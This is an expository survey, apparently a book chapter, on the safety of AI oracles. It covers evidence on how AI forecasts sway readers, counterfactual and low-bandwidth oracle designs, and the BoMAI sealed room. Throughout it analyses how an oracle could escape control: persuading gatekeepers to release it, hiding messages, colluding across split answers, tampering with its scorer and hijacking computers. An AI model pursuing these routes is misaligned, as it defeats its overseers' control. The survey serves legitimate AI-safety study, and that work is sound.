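Political persuasion is an imperfect guide to oracles, since people usually ask an oracle what will happen rather than what political views to hold. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the community moved towards the forecasts that three language models gave, with a correlation of 0.20.

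This could happen without any influence, because new information pulls good forecasters towards the truth and the models' forecasts also tend to lie in that direction. Spiro separated the two explanations with a regression:

$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(o - p_{\text{before}}) + \beta_2\,(p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{before}}) + \varepsilon.$$

Here Δ is the change in the community's forecast, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β₁ measures movement towards the truth, and β₂ measures any additional movement towards the models' forecast. Spiro estimated β₂ at 0.023, so the community moved an extra 0.23 points for every ten points between its old forecast and the models'. The estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and Spiro concluded that movement towards the truth fully explained the correlation.

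The result is weak evidence that AI forecasts don't influence people. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and the data are compatible with an effect three times as large. Spiro also generated the models' forecasts in 2025, so nobody on Metaculus could have read them in the winter of 2022–23. The test could detect only whether people using early ChatGPT had picked up tendencies that later models share. Metaculus users would have more reason to defer to a better oracle. They had little reason to defer to a model, because their own average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

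Controlled experiments show more directly that people use such advice. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an AI assistant. One assistant followed the methods of successful forecasters. The researchers told another to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). People who used either assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than people who used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. When the researchers left out one question with extreme answers, the improvement was 41% with the first assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

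People may have filtered out the flawed assistant's mistakes, but the assistant may also have been better than an unaided guess despite its biases. People can cope with general overconfidence much more easily than with an error placed where it will do the most damage.

People can even respond to a prediction they haven't seen. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested 1,305 people using Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take only Box B, which held either $3 or nothing, or take both it and Box A, which always held $1. The researchers told some of them that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take that box alone. Since the contents were fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone. Yet 41% took only Box B, compared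 with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In a second study, 42% to 45% took only Box B, compared with 15%.

No AI had predicted anything, and participants learned of the supposed prediction only after choosing. Believing that a predictor existed was enough to affect their choices. The earlier definition of influence leaves this effect out because it compares the effects of announcing different predictions. Naito and Shirado don't call the choice irrational, since philosophers have long disagreed about it. The effect isn't specific to AI, since predictions by human experts changed people's choices somewhat more than AI predictions did in hypothetical scenarios about situations such as job interviews.

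In a further experiment, the supposed AI made the same prediction in each of five rounds. When it always predicted that people would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, and more people learned to take both. Across the whole experiment, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictor had not improved. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. People simply learning that the box was empty would also produce this rise, but anyone who saw only the record would still conclude that the AI was getting better. Even in the fifth round, 31% of the people facing the empty box took only that box and got nothing.

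### Readers as a check

The safety case for an oracle depends on readers rejecting bad answers. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, so differences in accuracy explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

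This is bad news for casual readers, but careful ones may do better. The participants were having a short chat about politics and had little reason to look anything up. A bank regulator with a week, a library and colleagues might catch errors that the participants missed. The safety case depends on how often such a reader would catch them, which these experiments did not measure.

Readers also need to know how much weight to give an answer. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, its advice should multiply the odds of the answer it gives by four. A reader who starts at 20% should move to 50%, and one who starts at 50% should move to 80%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI of unknown reliability told people whether someone in an image was more likely to be over or under 21. The experiment suggests that people may not treat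 such advice as evidence of a known strength. An oracle that gives probabilities is less vague than one that says "more likely", but its readers still have to judge how reliable the probabilities are.

Knowing about an issue seems to help people resist persuasion a little. In the experiments with human persuaders, the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The evidence on knowledge of AI is mixed. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that users more familiar with how AI models work are less susceptible to persuasion. But in the box experiments, Naito and Shirado found that people with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the sure dollar, perhaps because they found it easier to believe that a computer could predict them.

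Telling readers that a text comes from an AI does not seem to be enough to stop it from persuading them. The American, Canadian and Polish voters knew they were talking to an AI, and it moved them anyway. More specific distrust can help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. But in that experiment ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, with instructions not to invent evidence, so the distrust made people less likely to accept a correction. A warning that makes readers discount every answer also makes the oracle less useful.

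Giving people more time to think might weaken the AI's effect on them, but the evidence is indirect. Slowing the AI and shortening its messages cut its effect by 4.2 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues changed both at once, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the extra time. The normal AI's effect also faded no faster than the human persuaders', which is evidence against the idea that it worked by rushing people past their objections. Waiting months before acting would remove most of the effect, but a regulator who fears a bank run within days can't wait that long.

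Another precaution, consulting a second AI system, may give little protection because two systems often make the same mistake and people rely heavily on their advice. On 568 questions, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a forecasting game with 69 players in which people advised by two AI systems gave about one-third of the weight to their own first estimate and the rest to the AI advice. If both systems were 30 points too high and the player's own estimate was right, the final forecast would be about 20 points too high.

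An adviser that expects the second opinion can also cancel it out. Liu and Sinchaisri model a reader who takes a weighted average of their own estimate m, the adviser's recommendation x and the second system's recommendation y:

$$D = \frac{m + u\,x + v\,y}{1 + u + v}.$$

D is the reader's final estimate, and the weights u and v are how precise the reader thinks the adviser and the second system are, relative to the reader's own judgement. Suppose the reader trusts the adviser, the second system and their own judgement equally, and both the reader and the second system initially put the chance of a bank run at 40%. To move the reader to 60%, the adviser can recommend 100%, since the average of 40, 40 and 100 is 60.

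If the reader unexpectedly skips the second opinion, the result is 70% and the adviser misses its target. In the model, the adviser misses only when it has to guess whether the reader will consult the other system, so gatekeepers should keep their checks unpredictable. The model doesn't account for the fact that real readers would probably lose trust in an adviser that announced 100%.

### What the experiments can say about a stronger oracle

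These effects are modest, which is some evidence that the reader is a strong barrier. Even the best persuaders moved the average opinion by little more than a tenth of the scale, and most of that shift disappeared within months. The actions people took required little sacrifice. Participants had also volunteered, and the researchers paid them for their attention, whereas most people outside a survey would close the window.

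Greater capability might not change this quickly either. In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a thousand times as much would add less than 5 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after initial training, so computing power is a poor measure of how persuasive a system could become.

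Someone who thinks the barrier is weak can treat the same results as a minimum, because general-use models given only simple written instructions beat world-champion debaters, and their readers hardly noticed the false claims. Averages are also the wrong measure if one persuaded gatekeeper is enough to release the system. If each conversation has a one in a thousand chance of persuading a gatekeeper to do so, a thousand independent conversations have a 63% chance of producing at least one release, but an experiment with a few hundred people would probably produce none. The conversations might not be independent, since someone who refuses firmly once may refuse every time, but that is a reason to choose gatekeepers carefully rather than to trust the average reader.

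The effect of long exposure is harder to judge. Suppose each conversation on an issue moves a reader 10 points, 40% of the effect survives a month, and effects add up. With one conversation a month, the total would settle at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points just after each conversation. With one a day and the same rate of forgetting, the total would far exceed the 100-point scale. Forgetting would then hardly limit the oracle's influence, which would depend instead on whether readers stop responding to arguments they have heard before. Existing experiments do not show whether they do, and the 2026 work with debaters and canvassers lists repeated conversations as a question for future research.

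With many readers, small shifts can also reinforce each other as people repeat what they have read. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* that hidden influences in how developers build AI could become dangerous when society amplifies them. They describe mechanisms and don't estimate the size of the effect, but the experiments would have missed such amplification because they measured people one at a time. An oracle that millions consult could shift all of them in the same direction, and a reader who doubts its answer may turn for advice to a colleague who has read the same one.

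The persuasion experiments also instructed or trained the models to persuade. They show that text can influence people, but not that a system asked for the probability of a bank run would try to influence them. Whether it would try depends on what its training rewards.

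## The counterfactual oracle: answering as if nobody will read

An oracle that earns a reward for accurate answers can gain by influencing its readers, because their reactions may make its answers come true. The simplest way to prevent this is to switch the oracle off, with no reward, before anyone reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that such an oracle would be safe but useless, since it would have no reason to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle design gives it a reason by rewarding accuracy, but only when nobody reads the answer.

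### How erasure works

Suppose someone asks for a quantity F that people can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer p, and a random process then determines whether anyone will read it. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. This ends the episode, which is the period over which its reward counts, and people read the answer only afterward. Occasionally an erasure happens instead, and nobody ever reads the answer. A machine stores it, waits three months, looks up the share price in a source chosen beforehand and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

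The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, p),$$

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F, p) \mid E].$$

The answer cannot change the probability of an erasure, so the oracle does best by maximising its expected score when its answer is erased. Making erasures rarer lowers the expected reward but doesn't change which answer maximises it.

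Armstrong and O'Rourke use scoring rules of the form

$$S(F, p) = g(p) + (F - p)\,g'(p),$$

where g is a strictly convex function, one whose graph always curves upwards. If m is the expected value of F given an erasure, the expected score is g(p) + (m − p)g′(p). This is the height, at m, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so its height at m is greatest when it touches the curve at m itself. The best answer is therefore

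$$p^* = m = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E].$$

This works only if m stays fixed while the oracle compares possible answers. It does, because nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer has no effect on F. If people did read it, changing p would also change m, and the oracle could gain by moving m to a more favorable value.

Even an output that would persuade people to release the oracle no longer earns it extra reward. If people read the output, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero, and if the output is erased, nobody reads it.

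In the earlier bank example, the probability of a run is 0.125 when nobody sees a forecast, so a counterfactual oracle answers 0.125. It gives a single answer even when the reaction function has several fixed points, because it does not have to choose among them.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with diagrams whose arrows stand for causal effects. When people read the answer, no arrow leads to the reward, because the reward is always zero. When a machine scores the answer, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. So the oracle has an incentive to influence the world only when its answer can't do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world beside a counterfactual one in which nobody reads the answer, and connects the reward only to the counterfactual world.

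The oracle also mustn't be able to predict or control the random process. If it could predict that people would read an answer, every possible answer would get zero reward, so it would have no incentive to be accurate. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) suggested using a chaotic physical process, or a past event whose recorded result nobody has yet revealed.

People can ask several questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is, but then the choice of scoring rule matters. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.5 and another 0.2. With g(p) = p², an honest oracle's expected score is 0.25 for naming the first and 0.04 for naming the second, so it names the first. With the squared-error penalty, its expected loss is 0.25 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so it would name the less likely one. The two rules lead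 to different answers only when the oracle, rather than people, chooses the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem by requiring g to be increasing.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so these baseline profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became

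$$\text{profit} = 0.7 \times \text{baseline} + 0.6 \times \text{forecast}.$$

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified only the company, and it learned only from erased episodes.

The oracle learned the baselines, and its squared error on erased episodes fell to zero. Its error stayed positive on the episodes that people read. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

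The setup determines the size of the remaining error. A forecast equal to the baseline b leads to a profit of 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b. The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. The typical miss is therefore about 4.4, compared with an average baseline of 12.5. More training on erased episodes cannot reduce this error, because the network already predicts exactly what its training rewards. Retraining on public results would reduce it by moving the forecasts towards the fixed point, as in the bank example.

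The experiment clearly shows the difference between the two kinds of prediction, but it is a weak test of safety because a network that learns one number for each of 26 labels cannot plan to manipulate anyone, with or without erasures.

### A forecaster on the moon and a scrubber

The design grew out of a puzzle posed by the AI safety researcher Benja Fallenstein. Before a tennis player's first match, a machine forecasts the results of ten matches. The player normally wins each match with probability 0.75. But if the machine has predicted ten losses, the player sees this partway through, loses heart and is certain to lose the last eight. A machine that maximises its number of correct forecasts will predict ten losses, because that gets 8.5 matches right on average, compared with 7.5 for predicting ten wins.

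Fallenstein noticed that the forecast enters the calculation twice, first by changing the results and then by being compared with them. To isolate the second effect, Fallenstein imagined another forecaster on the moon that can watch the matches but can't affect them. The machine on Earth outputs whatever the moon forecaster will predict. In practice, this means searching for a forecast that is at least as accurate as any other about the results it causes. Only a forecast of ten wins passes this test. A forecast of ten losses fails because, once the player has seen it, two wins followed by eight losses would get 9.5 right.

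Armstrong thought it would be much simpler to pass the machine's message through a randomised "scrubber" with a tiny chance of erasing it, and have the machine maximise its accuracy on the assumption that the message has been erased. This also produces ten wins, but the two methods give different answers when every forecast has some effect. For the bank, Fallenstein's method produces 0.227, the forecast that is correct once published, while the scrubber produces 0.125. Fallenstein's method therefore still needs a rule for choosing between fixed points when there are several, and Fallenstein suggested an arbitrary one.

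Another researcher who had discussed the scrubber with Fallenstein proposed a compromise, a chain of oracles. The first outputs nothing, and each later oracle forecasts what would happen if the previous one took its place. For the bank, the chain produces the same sequence of forecasts as retraining, so a few steps would bring the answer close to the correct public forecast. In longer chains, feedback between forecasts and readers is again a problem, because it determines which fixed point the chain approaches.

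### A version without rewards

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward or utility function, or whether a plain sequence predictor would be enough. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a sequence predictor is enough. The system receives a history h of past observations and predictions, and predicts the next observation. Whenever an erasure happens, the designers add a marker e to the history. The system's task is to give the best prediction of what follows h and e, whether or not an erasure is about to happen.

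The setup has to satisfy one condition. For any two predictions p and p′,

$$P(o \mid h, e, p) = P(o \mid h, e, p').$$

An erased prediction does not affect the next observation o. Engineers can try to ensure this by preventing information leaks, without knowing anything about the system's motives.

Armstrong suggested that comparing the system's predictions with and without the marker would show how manipulative a prediction might be. For the bank, the prediction is 0.125 with the marker and 0.227 without it. The comparison is useful but hard to interpret. Without the marker, the system is an ordinary self-confirming predictor, and if there are several fixed points, the size of the gap depends on which one it finds. A warning that prevents a disaster also produces a large gap, even though it isn't manipulative.

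Armstrong also generalised the method to systems that act. Designers may want such a system to ignore other routes by which it affects the world, besides people reading its predictions. They can have it evaluate each action as though the forbidden route carried what it would have carried after some default action. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a related oracle that plans in an imagined world where people face a blank screen. These methods simulate the erasure in the system's model of the world instead of carrying it out. The model must then accurately represent what people do when they get no answer, and real erasures are the most direct way to find out.

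Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, in machine learning terms, an erasure means the current question has become a training example. The system keeps learning while people use it, and a random process picks the training examples after it has answered. Christiano had pointed out that if the system can't predict which questions will be picked, it can't tell them apart from the questions whose answers people read, so it can't behave well only in training.

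### What erasures cost

Erasures have to actually happen. If a regulator asks whether a bank will fail and the answer is erased, the regulator must manage without it until the outcome is known. With an erasure rate of 1%, about one warning in a hundred is lost. This may be acceptable when predicting share prices, but much less so when a warning could have prevented a bank run.

Making erasures rarer reduces these losses but slows learning. To get 500 scored answers, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions at an erasure rate of 1%, and about 500 million at a rate of one in a million. *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a discussion of a critique by Michaël Trazzi, suggests that a slow learner might still be answering more or less at random when people read its answers, and might stumble on a dangerous message. A participant replied that this would be extraordinarily unlikely, because nothing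 pushes the oracle towards such messages. That seems right for random text, but it is less reassuring for a system that has already learned to write persuasively.

Trazzi also objected to giving a reward of zero whenever people read the answer, because a learning algorithm could treat those zeros as information about the answers. The zeros don't change which answer has the highest average reward, but they make the differences between answers harder to detect. If two answers' scores after an erasure differ by 0.04, their average rewards at a 1% erasure rate differ by only 0.0004. The simple remedy is to skip learning when people read the answer, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their experiment.

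Christiano made two further objections to relying on very rare events in his reply to Armstrong's 2015 proposal. A system that assumes something extremely unlikely has happened may draw strange conclusions about the world it is in. Its behaviour also becomes very sensitive to what people do in that unlikely case. In his example, a button sets off explosives with probability 99.9999%, and if it failed, the people in charge would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway.

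If an oracle went blank only once in a billion questions, its users would probably suspect a fault or an attack, and might shut down the bank's computers as a precaution. The oracle would then base every answer, including those that people read, on a world in which the computers were down. Christiano concluded that it was better to use reasonably likely events, so designers cannot avoid the drawbacks of erasures by making them extremely rare.

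### Asking again after an erasure

Someone who loses an answer will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects people to ask a second one, it will predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

In the bank example, suppose people keep asking identical oracles until they get an answer, and each oracle gives the same answer p. After any erasure, somebody eventually reads p, so the chance of a run is f(p). Each oracle predicts what will happen after its own erasure, so its best answer satisfies p = f(p), which gives 0.227 rather than 0.125. The oracles return to a fixed point even though a machine scores each one only when nobody reads its answer.

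Yesterday's forecast can act like a second oracle. Suppose the oracle makes a forecast every day, and depositors rely on yesterday's when today's is missing. If yesterday's forecast was p, the chance of a run on an erased day is f(p). An accurate oracle's forecasts will therefore climb from 0.125 towards 0.227, as they do under retraining. Armstrong's condition still holds, because today's erased forecast has no effect on today's outcome. But the oracle is no longer predicting what would happen in a world without forecasts.

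In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the design, one reader suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers would be erased too. With a 1% erasure rate, three erasures in a row have a probability of one in a million. A reply objected that the oracle would then base every answer on how people behave after a run of failures, when they would probably be very frustrated, and recommended making erasures rarer instead. Doing so brings back the difficulties Christiano described.

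Other people's oracles are harder to control. If two banks use separate random processes to decide when to withhold a forecast, the first bank's customers will often read the second bank's forecast when their own bank's is withheld. Sharing one random process would solve this, but every organisation with an oracle would have to agree to it.

With separate erasures, each oracle might also hide in its answers the design of a powerful AI that would reward the other oracle. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people might still read the second's and build the AI, which would then give the first a perfect score. An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer has no reason to include such a message, because the message benefits only the other oracle. But an oracle that expects similar systems to reason as it does might include the message on the assumption that the others will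 too. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* acknowledges that its diagrams assume the first kind of reasoning.

The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current episode. Another reader of *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that puts an escape message in every answer, knowing that somebody will eventually read one. The reply was that designers can define the reward so that it stops at the end of each episode. That determines what training rewards, but not necessarily what the trained system cares about. In a comment on Dai's post, Evan Hubinger suggested that systems that care about later episodes might be simpler or easier for training to find, even if training never rewards them for it.

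### Holes in the scorer and the box

In an erased episode, the oracle still scores higher if the world changes to match its answer. It just has no way to cause that change, so the design depends on a secure scorer and a closed box.

The scorer can be very simple because it only has to compare two numbers. Dai first thought that such a program could not be hacked. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is still a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argued that making it hard to hack is the boxing problem again, and that people would still be running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them.

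Dai came to accept much of this. Training might produce a model that tries to minimise the true difference between its answer and the outcome, or one that tries to make the scorer report a small difference. The two behave identically until one finds a way to tamper with the scorer, so their answers won't distinguish them before then. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its errors, does not itself reward tampering. He saw the problem as one of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model has the goal its designers intended.

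Dai then realised that even the first model would be dangerous if it could leave the box, because it could reduce the true difference by changing the outcome. The design needs a model that behaves as if it could not influence the outcome, even when it can. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce one.

Somebody else could also take control of the scoring. Dai gives the example of an oracle that predicts a hostile government or AI will one day control its training signal, and starts giving answers that benefit that government or AI. Short episodes would help, because the hostile party would have to gain control before the episode ended.

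Erasing an answer also does not undo side effects of the computation that produced it. In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) imagines an oracle that lacks the computing power for a calculation and accidentally hijacks computers around the world to do it. The computers remain hijacked whether or not anyone reads the answer. This kind of leak is plausible, given that Anthropic's supposedly isolated test models turned out to have internet access.

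SilentCal's remedy is an oracle that is certain its actions affect neither the outside world nor itself. It would have no reason to try to escape, and if the hijacked computers sent back a result, it would look for some other explanation. SilentCal acknowledged that this wouldn't work for a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever succeeds, which rules out much of machine learning. The remedy would also leave the oracle free to give self-fulfilling answers, so designers would still need erasures.

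### An answer about the wrong world

Even a perfectly built counterfactual oracle may not answer the question its readers meant to ask. Heitzig raises this objection to a suggestion made for Scientist AI, a later design for a system that only predicts. The suggestion is to ask what would happen if the answer were deleted or had no effect. People who ask this intend to read the answer, so they already know that the premise that they never see it will be false. The answer therefore "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what readers believe.

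For public forecasts, the objection is correct. A newspaper that prints 0.125 as the chance of a bank run could make the statement true by explaining that this would have been the chance without the forecast, but depositors would still not know how much danger they were in. The accidental effects of such answers are also not always small. In the company experiment, publishing the forecast raised profits by 30%. One participant in the discussion of Trazzi's critique had hoped the effects would be small because the oracle isn't looking for self-fulfilling answers.

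People making decisions often do want to know about a world that won't happen. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that when predictions guide the distribution of resources such as job training or hospital beds, they should be counterfactual. Decision makers need to know what each option would lead to, and a forecast that accounts for its own effects can hide this. If an employment service denies training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, the prediction may come true because of the denial.

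This supports asking counterfactual questions in general, but not always the one that erasure answers. Zezulka and Genin describe a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The risk was low because doctors had always sent those patients straight to intensive care. A counterfactual oracle would make the same prediction, because doctors who got no answer would continue their usual practice. If a doctor took this to mean that the patient could safely go home, the patient could die.

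To find out what would happen if the patient went home, the doctor has to ask about that option, and the hospital has to actually send the patient home if an erasure happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about asking whether a treatment works, since the oracle has a reason to answer well only if people will test the treatment after an erasure. Carrying out the option is reasonable when it is a treatment they were going to test anyway, but it would be unethical when the option is dangerous.

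The answer is most useful when reading it barely changes the outcome, as with the date of an eclipse, tomorrow's weather or the result of an experiment that will go ahead regardless. It is also useful to a regulator who asks in private what will happen to a bank if everyone carries on as usual, then tries to stop the prediction from coming true. It is least useful for questions about the reader's reaction, such as whether they will follow the oracle's advice. Heitzig notes that a counterfactual design has to set such self-referential questions aside.

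Armstrong later offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves, and that Dai's suggestions were the most useful. For example, an organisation might ask what report its research team would produce after a year's work. After an erasure, the team spends the year writing the report, and a machine compares it with the oracle's version. If there is no erasure, the organisation reads the oracle's version at once. With a 1% erasure rate, the team does the year's work for only about one in every hundred reports.

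However, these questions need long answers, and one of the remaining problems Dai lists is that an oracle may only be able to approximate the people it imitates. The approximation might write like a person but have values that no person has, and the organisation would read its answers 99 times out of 100.

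## Limiting how much gets out and when: the low-bandwidth oracle and the sealed room

Limiting what an oracle can write leaves it less room to persuade anyone, even if its training has gone wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which needs no erasures and can only pick its answer from a fixed list. Michael Cohen and two colleagues later proposed another design without erasures, in which the machine and its reader share a sealed room and nothing gets out until the machine has received its reward.

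### A list of permitted answers

The people asking the question write a list of allowed answers and check that none could lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest allowing more general answers by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, so a careful designer would have to use a low estimate.

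An answer chosen from a list of m options carries at most log₂ m bits of information. With thirty-two options, the limit is five bits, slightly more than one letter of the alphabet carries. A probability rounded to a whole percentage point fits into seven bits. Rankings can carry more than they seem to, since ten films can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, which amounts to nearly 22 bits.

The reward depends on the answer and on what happens next. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the coming week. If r(o) is the final rank of the company that the oracle names, its reward is

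$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}.$$

With five companies on the list, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third-best and 0 for the worst. People read the answer at once and can trade on it during the week.

The oracle's reward has to cover only the current question. An oracle that also counted rewards from later questions could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together get it released.

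People can reward the oracle using their own judgement instead of a formula. To find the most promising research project, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. A capable oracle could work out what they value. But they might favour the project because the oracle recommended it, and so might talented job seekers. *Contest*, Armstrong's announcement of his prizes for good oracle questions, describes a version that uses erasure to avoid this. If nobody sees the answer, the organisers fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. The oracle has to name the team it expects to outperform the others most consistently, and its recommendation no longer helps that team win.

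Contest entrants found these formats hard to use. Armstrong complained that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the oracles worked, and reminded them that every question needs an automated way to check the answer.

### Questions whose best answer survives being announced

Since people read every answer, self-fulfilling answers are possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They include a blank answer ∅ on the list, which stands for the oracle producing no output, and require that

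$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o') \mid o = \varnothing] = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o')].$$

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that scores best after accounting for the effect of announcing it. When the two match, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

Suppose people ask the oracle whether there will be a run on the bank from the earlier examples, and give it a reward of 1 for a correct "yes" or "no". If depositors treat "no" as a forecast of 0 and "yes" as a forecast of 1, then under the reaction function the chance of a run is 0.125 after "no" and 0.575 after "yes". So "no" is correct with probability 0.875 and "yes" with probability 0.575. The oracle's best answer is "no", which is also the answer most likely to be correct if the oracle stays silent. The question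 is therefore top answer preserving, even though a "yes" would have frightened many depositors.

At a more fragile bank, the chance of a run might still be 0.125 after "no" but 0.9 after "yes". The oracle then does better by answering "yes", which probably causes a run that would otherwise have been unlikely. Both answers belong on the list because neither would persuade anyone to release the oracle, but even a one-bit answer can make a bank fail.

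Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against these questions, in which the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it. People need to know something about the reaction function to recognise such questions, but less than they would need to find a fixed point. In the bank example, they only need to know whether "yes" would push the chance of a run above 0.875.

### Why two safe halves can make a dangerous whole

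Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. People can check all 32 answers each oracle is permitted to give, but the two answers can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and nobody has checked the combinations.

A single letter is harmless by itself, but several letters can spell an instruction. Armstrong and O'Rourke's numbers are just an illustration, since ten bits are only about two letters. But with the same method, twenty oracles could write a short sentence by contributing one letter each.

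The oracles can collude without communicating. Suppose each gets an average reward of 0.9 if both answer honestly, 1 if their answers combine into a message that frees them, and 0 if only one sends its half of the message. If an oracle thinks the other will send its half with probability q, its expected reward is q for sending its own half and 0.9(1 − q) for answering honestly. Sending is better whenever q is above about 0.47, and similar oracles may expect each other to cooperate, as in the earlier case of hidden messages.

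Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check each part separately. Suppose a water main has broken on one of a city's 1,024 streets, which are divided into 32 districts of 32. The first oracle names a district. Engineers confirm that the leak is there, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking a second oracle for the street. If the first oracle gave half of a dangerous message instead, it would fail the check and earn no reward. The method doesn't work for a lock with ten switches that opens only when all ten are right, because nobody can tell whether the first five are correct until the other five are too.

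### A room whose door ends the episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let the AI write at length but control when its output leaves the box. Their system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is "myopic" because it tries to maximize only the reward from the current episode.

An operator enters the room, the door locks and an episode begins. The machine prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and, at each step, a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this ends the episode first, and any remaining steps get zero reward. The episode also has a time limit. By the time the operator can act outside the room on anything the machine wrote, the machine has received all its reward from the episode, so even a successful plan to take control of a bank would bring it no more.

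The design needs both the sealed room and the short episode. The machine could use even a short episode to seize control of its own reward if it had an internet connection. If the room were sealed but rewards continued into later episodes, the machine could persuade the operator to do something outside the room that would increase its later rewards.

Cohen and colleagues describe a suitable room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. The computer is out of reach in a concrete wall, and the operator "types" by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system wipes the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. They consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. Their main worry is sound escaping through the solid supports. They also consider whether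 an operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but note that a human body stops only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

### How the machine learns

BoMAI considers many world-models, which are programs that predict its next observation and reward from its history and its latest action. Each world-model ν starts with a prior weight w(ν). After a history h, Bayes' rule makes its new weight

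$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)},$$

so models that gave what happened a higher probability gain weight. At the start of episode i, the machine takes the model with the most weight, written ν̂, and chooses the plan π that maximises

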